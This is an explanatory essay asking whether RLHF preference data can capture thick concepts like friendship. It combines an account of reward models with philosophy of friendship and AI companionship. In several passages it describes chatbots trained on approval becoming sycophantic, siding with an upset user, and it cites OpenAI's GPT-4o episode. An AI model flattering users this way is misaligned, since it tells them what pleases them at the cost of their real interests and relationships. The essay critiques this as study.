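# Can preference-based reward signals capture thick ethical concepts such as friendship?

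## Thick concepts and how AI systems learn from preferences

Companies train AI chatbots in stages. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and the company then adjusts it so that its replies suit its users. Much of this adjustment relies on evidence of people's preferences, such as which of two replies a person picked, a thumbs-up, or a return visit the next day. Philosophers call ideas such as friendship, love and loyalty thick concepts because they both describe a relationship and evaluate it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system can learn such concepts from people's preferences.

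Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that her oldest friend forgot her birthday and that she means to cut the friend off. The chatbot drafts two replies. In reply A, it takes Ana's side and says that the friend has shown how little she cares and that Ana deserves better. In reply B, it asks what the friend has been going through lately and suggests a call. If Ana or a paid rater picks A as the better reply, the company records Ana's message, the two replies and the choice, but not the reason for it. The record would be the same whether the person choosing thought that a friend of so many years should have remembered, found B preachy, liked the warmth of A, or was hurrying to finish a batch of ratings.

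### Thin and thick

A rater's mark beside response A amounts to "better", which is about as thin as an evaluative word can be. Thin concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong express an evaluation with little or no description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts them with thick concepts such as kind, tactful, selfish and cruel. Calling an act bad tells the listener almost nothing about what happened, whereas calling it selfish implies that the person put herself ahead of others to some degree, which is not true of many bad acts.

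The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* includes two examples that are closer to Ana's trouble, "betray" and "treachery". If Ana says that her friend betrayed her, she condemns the friend and also claims that the friend broke a trust. A forgotten birthday probably does not amount to that, and somebody could tell her so. If she says only that the friend behaved badly, others have much less to check.

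The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) and said such concepts have two features. Their use is "guided by the world", meaning that whether the word fits depends on how things are. It is also "action-guiding", meaning that when the word fits, someone often has a reason to act. Loyalty has both features. Whether Ana's friend is loyal depends on what the friend has done over the years, such as keeping Ana's secrets or visiting her in the hospital. If the friend is loyal, Ana has a reason to call her before ending the friendship over one missed occasion.

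Williams thought that thin concepts guide action without being guided by the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moral realists, who believe there are facts about value, reject this because they think the world also guides how we apply "wrong". So guiding action and being guided by the world work better as a way to recognize thick concepts than as a definition of them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a thick concept can be separated into a plain description and a thin evaluation.

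Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from "thick description", a phrase the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used in the late 1960s for accounts of what people do that include their intentions and purposes as well as their bodily movements. "She held a phone to her ear for ten minutes" is a thin description, and "she apologised to a friend she had neglected" is a thick one. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up the phrase in 1973 and stressed what such details mean within a particular culture. Neither Ryle nor Geertz required a thick description to evaluate anything. Williams added that requirement, but the distinction is older than the label. In 1952 R. M. Hare separated primarily evaluative words from those that are only secondarily evaluative. Geertz's interest in culture did carry over into discussions of thick concepts. Societies can differ in what they count as courage, and they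 surely differ in what they expect a friend to do on a birthday.

Some philosophers describe certain concepts as having a "dual character", and their usual example is "artist". A person who makes sculptures for a living is an artist by one standard but may not be one by the standard of what an artist ought to be. "Friend" seems to work the same way. Ana can say that a woman has been her friend for twenty years and then add that she was never really a friend, without seeming to contradict herself. The difference between thick and dual character concepts matters little for training a chatbot, because on either account "friend" has both descriptive and evaluative content, and a rater who marks one reply as better than another supplies only a verdict.

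*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference itself a thin concept in this sense. Mathematically, a preference is an ordering of two options, and it encodes only "betterness".

### From a choice to a score

The usual way to turn such orderings into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which sought a way to teach tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot easily write down as a rule. The work used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method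 at OpenAI to a language model that answers all kinds of requests. Here is what their procedure would do with Ana.

The first step is sampling, in which the starting model answers Ana's message more than once. This model has already learned from example replies that people wrote. It generates text partly at random, so one run can produce A and another B.

A labeler then compares the replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had each rank four to nine replies at a time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on a pair a little under three quarters of the time. Much information is lost at this stage. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as impossible to compare, then left those pairs out of the data. Other companies have asked labelers how much better one reply is, on a scale of up to eight points. But according to Lambert in *Lecture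 8* of a course on RLHF, nearly everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The resulting preference comparison shows that the labeler chose A over B, but not why.

Next, the company fits a reward model. This is a second neural network, which takes in a message and a reply and puts out a single number, the score. Nobody tells the network what the score for reply A ought to be. It has to find scores that make sense of the recorded choices, and the link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

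P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies, and P(A over B) is the probability that a person picks A. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win. Each recorded pair adds a penalty of −log P(chosen over rejected), which is large when the network scored the rejected reply well above the chosen one. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the total penalty small.

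The probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to every reply to Ana would leave them unchanged, so a score does not measure how good a reply is in absolute terms. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as "deliberately minimal" and recommends it for its simple penalty, while conceding that it misses some of the reasons why preferences vary. One limit is that the gap can be the same whether 73 people in a hundred firmly support A or all hundred lean mildly towards it. A network is fitted so that it can score replies no one has compared. Whatever it learned from Ana's case, whether taking sides, warmth or length, will affect the score of a reply to someone else's quarrel.

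In the last step, the chatbot trains against the reward model. It writes replies to a large stock of messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more probable. The score is the reward signal, the number that training pushes the chatbot to increase. A penalty keeps the chatbot near its starting point, so training maximises the score minus some multiple of how far the chatbot has drifted. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if the penalty is weak, even a small difference in score between two replies can move a large amount of probability. So a modest majority of raters preferring reply A could produce a chatbot that takes the user's side nearly every time.

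*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular variant that uses the same comparisons and formula but adjusts the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values". Halpern and colleagues add that the standard method treats labelers as interchangeable. When two of them disagree about Ana, the method counts the disagreement as noise around a shared judgment, although the labelers may have different ideas of what friends owe each other.

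### Comparisons, ratings and return visits

The signal discussed so far is a comparison made by someone hired to make it. Companies also collect other signals, and discussions of "preference data" often don't distinguish between them.

A considered comparison comes from a person who has instructions and sees both replies. OpenAI's contractors in 2022 passed a screening test, worked from detailed guidance and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, because people make these judgments under instructions, in a cultural setting and often in a hurry, and they may reward a confident reply that is wrong. Unlike Ana, a labeler has never met the friend and will not live with the result. Outsiders can seldom find out what the labeler was looking for because, as Lambert remarks,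 labs normally keep their instructions private.

Quick ratings come from the user, as when Ana presses a thumbs-up or a heart under the reply she got. She knows far more about the friendship than any contractor, but she has seen only one reply, and she may press the button while she is still angry. Ratings are also scarce and unevenly spread. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand. The hearts clustered in a few areas, including personal writing and what the paper calls "AI bonding", and often came at the end of a conversation.

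An engagement signal measures use, such as how long the conversation lasts or whether Ana opens the app again the next day. Nobody judges the replies themselves. If reply A leads to an hour of talk about the friend's failings, while reply B leads Ana to close the app and make the call, A scores much higher on conversation length.

These signals roughly match three meanings of "preference" that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish: a judgment that one option is better all things considered, a liking for it, and a disposition to choose it. A labeler's comparison of both replies, made with a page of guidance, comes closest to the judgment. A heart mostly records liking, and a return visit records behaviour. The differences may not matter much in a choice between two brands of coffee, but they matter for Ana because she could enjoy reply A, keep coming back for more of it, and still think on reflection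 that she needed B.

In practice, ratings and measures of engagement are not always separate. Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention, meaning whether a new user was still active in the second week, as a proxy for satisfaction. Hearts did best, and a rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. So the heart, a quick rating, was used in training partly because it predicted engagement.

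### How current systems combine them

No large company now relies on one reward model alone. Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on three: one for helpfulness, fitted to annotators' comparisons, one for safety, and one for the likelihood that a user would react with a heart. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals take into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. Before a release, OpenAI tries the new model on a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use together.

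Such a mixture may still use ratings alongside written principles. OpenAI explained in its earlier statement on the same episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models how to apply its principles. If one principle is that the model should support the user, these ratings help determine what counts as support when Ana is angry.

Automated graders have taken over much of the labelers' work. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and many newer teams use judgments from another AI model instead, according to the RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the grader receives the full constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, along with several replies to one message. It explains in two or three sentences which reply best fits the constitution,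 then gives that reply's number. In a second setup, the grader scores each reply on a list of separate items, and the researchers can adjust the weight of each item.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with conversations much like Ana's. One model writes weighted criteria for each conversation, and an AI judge scores replies against them. But the model that writes the criteria is itself trained in part on preference pairs, and it earns more reward when its criteria favour the reply people chose. People's comparisons are thus used to judge the criteria rather than the replies themselves. A criterion such as "asks about the friend's situation" would do well if it helped to predict people's choices, and badly if people kept choosing A.

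The overall training recipe has also changed. The RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes a shift from the single pipeline of 2022 to the 2026 practice of training many specialist models and merging them into one. Over the same period, rewards that a program can verify became central to training. These rewards work for a sum or a piece of code, but Ana's message has no answer key, and developers still use preferences in such cases. One of Lambert's examples of a question without a right answer is "Which tone is kinder?" Kind is a thick concept, and developers record the answer as a choice between two replies.

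### The question and four answers

If a company trained a system on millions of choices like the one between A and B, could the system learn to respond to what makes a friend loyal or a quarrel worth mending, or would it learn only what people like to read when they are hurt?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentism" for the view that preferences adequately represent what people value, including friendship, and that an AI system should satisfy those preferences. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) finds the assumption behind this view in most AI systems now in wide use.

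Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the opposing view. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and thick concepts, and that a preference ordering alone does not preserve these.

According to the objective list theory of well-being, friendship is good for Ana whether or not she or anyone else prefers it, so even a perfect record of preferences could be misleading about what is good for her.

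According to the last view, the problem is the preference signal, and a richer signal would fix it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), for example, calls for "thick models of value" that can distinguish love and community from passing tastes, fads and addictions.

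## What friendship, love and loyalty require

When Ana complains about the forgotten birthday, she relies on some idea of what friends owe each other. To answer her well, a chatbot would have to be sensitive to that idea, and philosophers have disagreed about its content since Aristotle. Their accounts range from strict ones, under which few people have more than one or two real friends, to loose ones, under which two colleagues who eat lunch together once a week are friends.

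### Caring about a friend for her own sake

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished friendships of pleasure, utility and virtue by why each person loves the other. Ana might love her friend for being good company, for driving her to work, or for her honesty and generosity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* describes a puzzle about these distinctions. All three kinds seem to involve wishing the friend well for the friend's own sake, but if Ana wishes her friend well only because of the lifts, her concern is for herself. Most modern philosophers therefore treat friendships of pleasure and utility as deficient and write about friendships of virtue.

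John Cooper thinks this misreads Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friendship*, Cooper takes "because she is useful" to give a cause, not a justification. On this reading, the lifts brought the two women together, but Ana now wishes her friend well in response to what her friend has been and done. The goodwill can survive if the friend sells the car, because what first produced it may be quite different from what it is for.

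Nearly every modern account of friendship requires mutual caring. Friends have to be glad when things go well for each other, upset when they go badly, and ready to act for each other's good without an ulterior motive. People can love someone who has never heard of them, but an unrequited friendship makes no sense. Alfano, in *Friendship and the Structure of Trust*, adds that each friend's attitudes must be directed at the other person in particular, and that the two sets of attitudes must match.

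### How close friends have to be

Colleagues may care about each other too, so philosophers usually add intimacy as a requirement for friendship. Laurence Thomas explains intimacy as mutual self-disclosure. Friends tell each other what they would tell nobody else, which makes them vulnerable to each other and creates trust. Ana meets part of this standard by confiding in the chatbot, but the disclosure isn't mutual because the chatbot has no secrets to share.

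Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett mock this as "the secrets view". They think friends trust each other with much more than private information. Friends rely on each other's goodwill in general, and often on each other's judgment, so a friend who sees Ana harming herself should normally step in. Elizabeth Telfer looks for a "sense of a bond" in shared interests or a similar way of thinking.

Cocking and Kennett argue that friends let themselves be "directed" and "interpreted" by each other. Someone with no interest in opera goes to one because her friend loves it, and comes to love it too. Someone else learns from a friend's admiration that she is tenacious, and begins to see herself differently. The chatbot also interprets Ana in both replies. It describes her as someone who has put up with too much in reply A, and as someone generous enough to call first in reply B. If she talks to the chatbot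 every evening, she may come to see herself in one of these ways.

Friends also do things together, partly for the sake of doing them together. Two neighbours who trade a day's fence-building for a day's house-painting may be friends, but the trade alone doesn't make them so. Bennett Helm, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks that friends form a "plural agent", a pair who jointly care about certain things, including the relationship itself. Tennis partners and life partners differ in what they jointly take their relationship to be. Nancy Sherman reads a stronger ideal into Aristotle, in which friends work out together how to live. The worry is that this would leave neither friend much independence.

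Philosophers disagree about how far a friend should correct a friend. Those who follow Aristotle closely expect true friends to be each other's role models and moral critics, and Kristján Kristjánsson compares a friend who never challenges one's flaws to a partner in a codependent relationship. Pismenny and Brogaard, in *Vices of Friendship*, find this too moralistic. Friends sometimes influence each other for the worse, and in their view such a friendship can still be deep and genuine. They look instead for closeness, emotional intimacy, trust and a shared identity as friends. Daniel Koltonski takes a middle position on moral disagreements, arguing that a friend should make sure the other person is thinking the matter through properly and then defer to her decision, even if it seems wrong.

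These views lead to different judgments of the two replies to Ana. Kristjánsson would presumably object to A, whereas Pismenny and Brogaard allow that a true friend might just grumble along with her. Koltonski's friend would ask the questions in B and then accept Ana's answer. So a rater who picks A may hold a respectable view of friendship that some philosophers share, rather than misunderstanding it.

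### Why a better friend is no replacement

Suppose Ana meets a woman who is funnier and kinder than her old friend and never forgets a birthday. If good qualities justify a friendship, Ana seems to have a reason to replace her old friend. Almost everyone finds this objectionable, just as many people would refuse to give up a friend for money. Philosophers call this the problem of fungibility, because a friend apparently can't be replaced without loss the way a ten-pound note can.

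David Velleman and Niko Kolodny explain this in different ways. For Velleman, love responds to the person herself, and a person's value does not allow comparison and exchange. For Kolodny, love is a way of valuing a relationship. The newcomer may have every merit, but she and Ana do not share a twenty-year history. David Brink argues similarly that unless the shared history of friends matters in itself, nothing justifies Ana's concern for her friend in particular, rather than for anyone with the same virtues. Jennifer Whiting distinguishes reasons for starting a friendship from reasons for continuing it. Another woman's qualities could equally have given Ana reasons to start a friendship, but her reasons for continuing this one lie in her history of mutual concern with her friend.

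In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Helm doubts that a shared history is enough to justify keeping a friend. If the friend goes through a bad patch and loses the virtues that first attracted Ana, their past explains why Ana is still attached to her, but it is less clear that it justifies staying. Appealing to general good qualities instead would again give Ana a reason to replace her friend with someone who has more of them. Kolodny would answer that the relationship is itself the reason and needs no further one. Whoever is right, people who have the concept of a friend do resist replacing one with someone better, and a system that had learned the concept would have to predict that. Reply A's remark that Ana "deserves better" treats her friend as replaceable.

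Velleman also objects to the common idea that loving someone means wanting to benefit her. A lover preoccupied with the beloved's interests, he writes, would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". He may feel love at the thought of a close friend without any urge to do something for her. Pismenny and Brogaard don't go quite that far, but they agree that wanting to help follows from love and does not define it. A chatbot built to offer help in every message could easily fail to reflect this distinction.

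Loyalty raises a related difficulty. T. M. Scanlon argues that a person who values friendship does not simply try to bring about as much of it as possible. Someone who betrayed one friend to gain several new ones would not be showing how much she valued friendship. Thomas Hurka replies that Scanlon assumes a contested view of value, on which friendship should be respected as well as promoted. Hurka may be right, but it is hard to describe loyalty without mentioning respect for the friendship.

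Loyalty may affect what a friend believes. Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller argue that a good friend is partial in her beliefs, which conflicts with the impartial standards people ordinarily use to judge evidence. A loyal friend who hears that Ana has behaved badly, for example, will look harder for an innocent explanation than a stranger would. Jason Kawall replies that the normal standards leave enough room for reasonable optimism about one's friends, and that going beyond them gives a person a false picture of her friend and puts the friendship at risk. Evidence about a friend's motives is usually thin, and in those cases a person should behave in much the same way on either view.

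### Looser friendships

All of this may describe an ideal that most friendships do not meet. Phelan raised this objection in 2019, and *On the Basis of Friendship* sets it out before replying. People use the word "friend" for colleagues who have lunch a couple of times a week and for tennis partners who meet only on the court, and they don't seem to mean it in a special or lesser sense. Many of these pairs don't care deeply for each other. Phelan concludes that an account of friendship should cover them too.

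Phelan suggests that all friends have changed the rules together. Strangers in a given culture follow norms about personal space, money and topics of conversation. One person departs from a norm, perhaps by making fun of the other's serve, and watches for the reaction. If the other laughs, teasing becomes part of how they behave with each other, but if he is hurt, the first person takes it back. Phelan calls this collaborative norm-manipulation. He also thinks friends need a "mutual positive disposition", which can fall well short of love.

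The reply is that it matters which norms the friends must change. If they are the norms of an existing role, such as colleague, the lunch companions may not qualify, because they can enjoy each other's company while behaving exactly as colleagues normally do. If they are the norms for strangers, too many people qualify. Two business partners who chose each other purely for their skills discuss their finances and make large claims on each other's time, but nobody would call them friends for that. Phelan can exclude them only by requiring the mutual positive disposition to be something like liking or caring about the other person. But then the liking explains why the norms change, just as people say that two women hug because they are friends and would find the reverse odd.

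The reply is persuasive about what comes first, but Phelan's examples remain useful. Friends decide between themselves much of what they expect of each other. Some would let a forgotten birthday pass without comment, and others have never missed one in twenty years. A chatbot cannot tell from Ana's message alone which kind of friendship she has, so it has a good reason to ask her.

### Is "friend" a thick concept?

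Chappell's working assumption in *Three Friendships* (2024) is that friendship is a thick concept. In an example from the film *Shrek*, Shrek asks Donkey why he came back after being treated so badly, and Donkey answers that friends forgive each other. "Because we are friends" links a situation to something a person should do, much as "because I promised" does. Chappell also thinks friendship is a role, like that of parent or lifeguard, but one whose duties have become unclear to most people. Chappell doubts that we can use any simple theory to tell when the appeal to friendship is apt.

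The phrase "a true friend" suggests that "friend" is a dual-character concept. Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman introduced the term in 2013 and proposed that such concepts have two standards for membership. One is a set of concrete features, and the other is a value that those features normally serve.

Reuter, Löschke and Betzler (2020), in *What is a colleague?*, tested both possibilities. They tested for thickness by telling 160 people that Tom had used a certain word about Max and asking whether Tom was expressing a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Most did not think "colleague" expressed a positive attitude, while "friend" scored significantly higher. They tested for dual character by asking 91 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how natural it sounded to say that a woman is in one sense clearly a friend but ultimately not a friend at all. The average was 4.53 for "friend",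 4.16 for "colleague" and 3.27 for "coworker". "Friend" therefore passed both tests, although 4.53 is only a little above the midpoint. *True Traitors and False Friends* also treats "loyal person" as a dual-character concept, and reports that "traitor" and "enemy" behave similarly.

In *Are there really any dual-character concepts?*, Phillips and Plunkett (2023) doubt that the category exists. In three studies, they found that supposedly ordinary terms can produce the same pattern of answers, that supposedly dual-character terms often fail to produce it, and that changing the conversation around a sentence can change the result. They suspect that people simply use words flexibly in different contexts.

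The dispute matters for whether friendly behaviour is enough to make someone a friend. If "friend" has two standards, a person can meet the concrete one by calling and giving birthday presents, but fail the other because she never cared. If Phillips and Plunkett are right, the standard people apply depends on the conversation, and someone who calls a chatbot "a friend" may mean very little by it.

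### The hospital visit

In 1976 Michael Stocker described a hospital visit in which only the visitor's motive is wrong. The patient is pleased that her friend has come and says so. In Pismenny and Brogaard's retelling, the friend explains that she always tries to do her moral duty, and that visiting is her duty as a friend. She has done everything a friend would do, but the patient is still likely to feel let down.

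Stocker used the example to criticize moral theories. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best overall results. If the visitor comes to produce the best results, her motive has little to do with the patient herself. If the visitor comes out of affection, her motive is not the reason consequentialism gives for coming. Stocker called this split between motive and reason "moral schizophrenia". He thought duty-based theories had the same problem, because a rule about helping one's friends applies to whoever the friends happen to be, and someone acting on it would do things that were only "as if friendly".

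Bernard Williams made a similar point with the example of a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought that she is his wife would be enough to motivate him.

Peter Railton replied in 1984 that a moral standard can justify a motive without being part of it. The world goes better if people are disposed to help their friends out of direct concern for them, so a consequentialist has reason to cultivate that disposition. When her friend falls ill, she visits because she is worried about him. Her theory is not her motive, and she would reconsider only if she found that her way of living was indefensible. The disposition will sometimes lead her to do less good than she could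 have, but Railton expects it to do more good over a lifetime.

Neera Badhwar thinks the consequentialist standard still interferes with friendship. Railton's consequentialist must value her friend for his own sake, but only as long as doing so promotes the overall good, and Badhwar finds these two attitudes incompatible. Defenders of Railton answer that what justifies an act need not be part of the motive for it, so the dispute is about how closely motives must match justifying reasons.

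### A system trained to please

In the usual training, the company uses the score to adjust the chatbot. By the time Ana writes, training has left the chatbot with certain tendencies, and it need not calculate any score to answer her. It is therefore not quite accurate to put the chatbot in the place of Stocker's visitor and say that it comforts Ana only for the sake of the reward. Railton's distinction applies here. A company could in principle use approval as the background standard and end up with a system that attends directly to Ana's good, much as Cooper's friends began with usefulness and ended with goodwill.

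Badhwar's objection is harder to answer, because training preserves a tendency only while it scores well. If raters reward replies that help Ana think, the tendency to give such replies will remain. If they keep choosing reply A, further training will gradually remove it. The standards also differ, since Railton's agent is judged by the overall good, which includes her friend's good, whereas a chatbot trained on approval is judged by what people like to read.

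*With Friends Like These* (Lott and Hasselberger, 2025) describes a heartless veterinarian who treats animals excellently but only for the money, and would as soon harm them if that paid better. Watching him on an ordinary day would not reveal this. An observer would have to see what he did when the animals' health conflicted with making money. Similarly, a tendency to please Ana and a tendency to care for her produce the same reply whenever she likes what is good for her, so comparisons between replies can distinguish the two only when a good reply disappoints her.

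A chatbot may have no motives at all. If so, the argument from motives rules it out as a friend, but does not settle whether the chatbot's conduct towards Ana is reliably good for her.

### Can an AI be a friend?

People already treat chatbots as friends. *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (Helton, 2026) reports that twenty percent of high school students have used AI romantically or know someone who has, and that the maker of the companion app Replika calls it an "AI best friend".

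John Danaher gave the best-known defence of such friendships in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He argues that robots can plausibly be friends even by Aristotle's demanding standard of virtue. Critics say that a robot only fakes the signs of friendship. Danaher replies that people never observe the inner life of their human friends either. They infer goodwill from consistent behaviour, and he thinks it would be unfair to demand more of a robot that behaved as consistently.

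A weakness of this answer is that behaviour is better evidence in some cases than in others. A person's kind words suggest that she cares, partly because people who don't care often don't say them. Signs of friendship become weaker evidence the more directly training targets them. A company that trains a chatbot on approval selects for kind words directly, so Ana would read them whether or not anything in the chatbot cared about her.

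The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* (2025) holds that AI systems cannot display the mutuality and authenticity that friendship needs. Weijers and Munn answer part of this charge in *Rejecting the appropriate sentimentality criterion*. They argue that felt love and care are a sign of friendship but should not be a condition of it.

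Lott and Hasselberger argue that even if Ana does not mind that the chatbot can't care about her, she cannot be a friend to it. Being a friend means caring about the other's good for its own sake, which makes sense only if the other has a good of its own. Cactus is good for a camel because of the camel's own needs, but whether an oil change is good for a car depends entirely on what people want cars for. Lott and Hasselberger think that chatbots, like cars and staplers, have no good of their own.

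They consider the objection that chatbots, unlike staplers, talk about their feelings. In response, they imagine Lamentbot, a program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise. Lamentbot works well when its character is wretched. A virus that made it repeat the word "fourteen" would be bad for the software, but it would be strange to call that a further misfortune for the character. So a user who worries about her chatbot companion may be worrying about a depicted person, as readers worry about people in novels.

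This argument also bears on more generous views of friendship. Kate Darling compares robots to pets, and Nancy Jecker defends "e-friendships" in which affection runs only one way. Lott and Hasselberger accept that people can love what does not love them back, but point out that a dog has a good of its own. Helen Ryland argues in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* that friendship comes in degrees and that some degree is already possible with social robots. She still requires mutual goodwill, and Lott and Hasselberger reply that a design that prevents a robot from harming people does not show that the robot wishes them well.

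Their case depends on the claim that present systems have no interests of their own, so it would fail for a future system that had some. They also conclude that the whole idea of a tool to fix loneliness is misguided, but this does not follow merely from the claim that tools cannot be friends. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, agrees that chatbots cannot be ideal friends, since they cannot care about us, but notes that many human friendships fall short of the ideal and are still useful or enjoyable. Hornsby (2026), in a doctoral thesis, argues that "quasi-friendships" with robots are less valuable than human friendships and have no place in the ideal human life.

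### Being a friend and respecting friendships

Most of this debate concerns whether an AI can be Ana's friend. A company might aim only to build an AI that respects the friendships she already has. A good family doctor does this for her patients without being their friend. She needs to understand what friendship is and why it matters to them, but she does not need to love them or share a history with them. None of the arguments about motives, mutual care or a good of one's own shows that an AI could not do the same.

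Danaher adopts a version of this aim as a fallback, arguing that even robots that are not virtue friends could complement and enhance friendships between people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) likewise lists better relationships with other humans among the possible benefits of AI companions. Elder's (2016) warning against "manufacturing false friends" concerns the more ambitious aim. Elder worried that geriatric patients might take a robot for a real friend, and preferred designs unlikely to fool anyone, such as the robotic seal Paro.

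The two aims can conflict. A chatbot that was loyal to Ana in the way Stroud and Keller describe would give her the benefit of the doubt and read the birthday story in her favour, so its reply would look a lot like reply A. It would not extend the same charity to the absent friend. Reply B does so by asking what the friend has been going through, which helps Ana to be loyal herself. A rater who asks "which reply is more like a friend?" could therefore choose differently from one who asks "which reply is better for her friendship?", and nobody could tell from the record which question either rater had in mind.

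An AI that was to be Ana's friend would need to have most of the following features itself. One that was to respect her friendships would need only to recognise them in her life and give them weight:

- care for the other person's own good, which continues when it earns no thanks
- reciprocity, so that each cares about the other and both know it
- attachment to a particular person, whom a better candidate could not replace
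- a shared history that gives the friends reasons to act now
- activities that they pursue partly for the sake of doing them together
- willingness to influence each other, which may include saying something unwelcome
- loyalty, including some benefit of the doubt
- terms that the friends have settled between themselves, and that may not suit another pair

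## The case that preferences are enough

Preferentists can accept a demanding account of friendship and still hold that Ana's preferences are all an AI system needs to know to work out what is good for her. They argue that if loyalty and a shared history make her life better, it is because she wants them, so a full account of her preferences would already include them. Preferentists defend this view with a theory of welfare, a broad notion of preference, a point about how reward models work, and a political argument against imposing values on people.

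### Wanting a real friend

According to the desire-fulfilment theory, a life goes well for a person to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a desire is fulfilled only if the desired thing really happens, and that the person need not know about it or feel anything. If Ana wants a friend who cares about her, a companion app that merely imitates caring leaves that desire unfulfilled, however content she feels. Hedonists, who think that only pleasant experience is good for a person, find it harder to say what she is missing. This is the point of Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience one likes.

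In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi thought that people want to actually be loved and respected, and would not settle for "a fool's paradise", even one that felt exactly the same. He added the practical reason that people who build their lives on false assumptions will also base important decisions on them. For example, someone might turn down a job in another city to stay near a friend who doesn't care about her.

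Many desire theorists explain why wanting something should make it good by appealing to internalism about well-being, a principle Peter Railton stated in 1986. It holds that whatever is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her at all. Nearly everyone wants friends, so desire theory can explain why friendship looks like a universal good. Heathwood suggests that, for the rare person with no interest in friends, it may be at least as plausible that friendship would do him no good as that it would.

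Some desire theorists count only the fulfilments and frustrations that a person is aware of. They are responding to cases like Derek Parfit's, in which he meets a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wants him to be cured. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it, and it seems odd to say that Parfit's life has gone better. On this version of the theory, a false friend still doesn't give Ana what she wants, but the deception doesn't make her life worse if she never finds out. Heathwood notes the same consequence for someone whose spouse has a secret affair.

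Ordinary judgments are also less firm than Harsanyi's. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, describes experiments by Kneer and Haybron about a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants judged his well-being mainly by his cheerfulness, but gave the deception more weight when rating whether his life was good or enviable. Some of the paper's own studies were about a painter. His happiness, his success and whether he got what he wanted all affected how well people thought his life had gone, and happiness had an especially strong effect. Participants were rating a stranger's life, not saying what they wanted for themselves, so Harsanyi may still be right about what people want, but raters won't necessarily mind a pleasant counterfeit of friendship.

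### Whole lives instead of clicks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "preference" in a much broader sense than a choice between two replies. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a person's objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Suppose reply A leaves a 60% chance that Ana will have lost her friend by next year, and reply B a 20% chance. In Russell's sense, Ana's preference is between two lotteries over whole lives, including who visits her in hospital when she is seventy, and an evening of pleasant agreement is a very small part of either.

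Preferences over whole futures can also take history into account. Many AI methods add up a reward for each moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a sum cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. A utility function over entire histories doesn't have this problem. It could rank a life in which Ana stands by a friend of twenty years above one in which she replaces her friend every year with a slightly better one.

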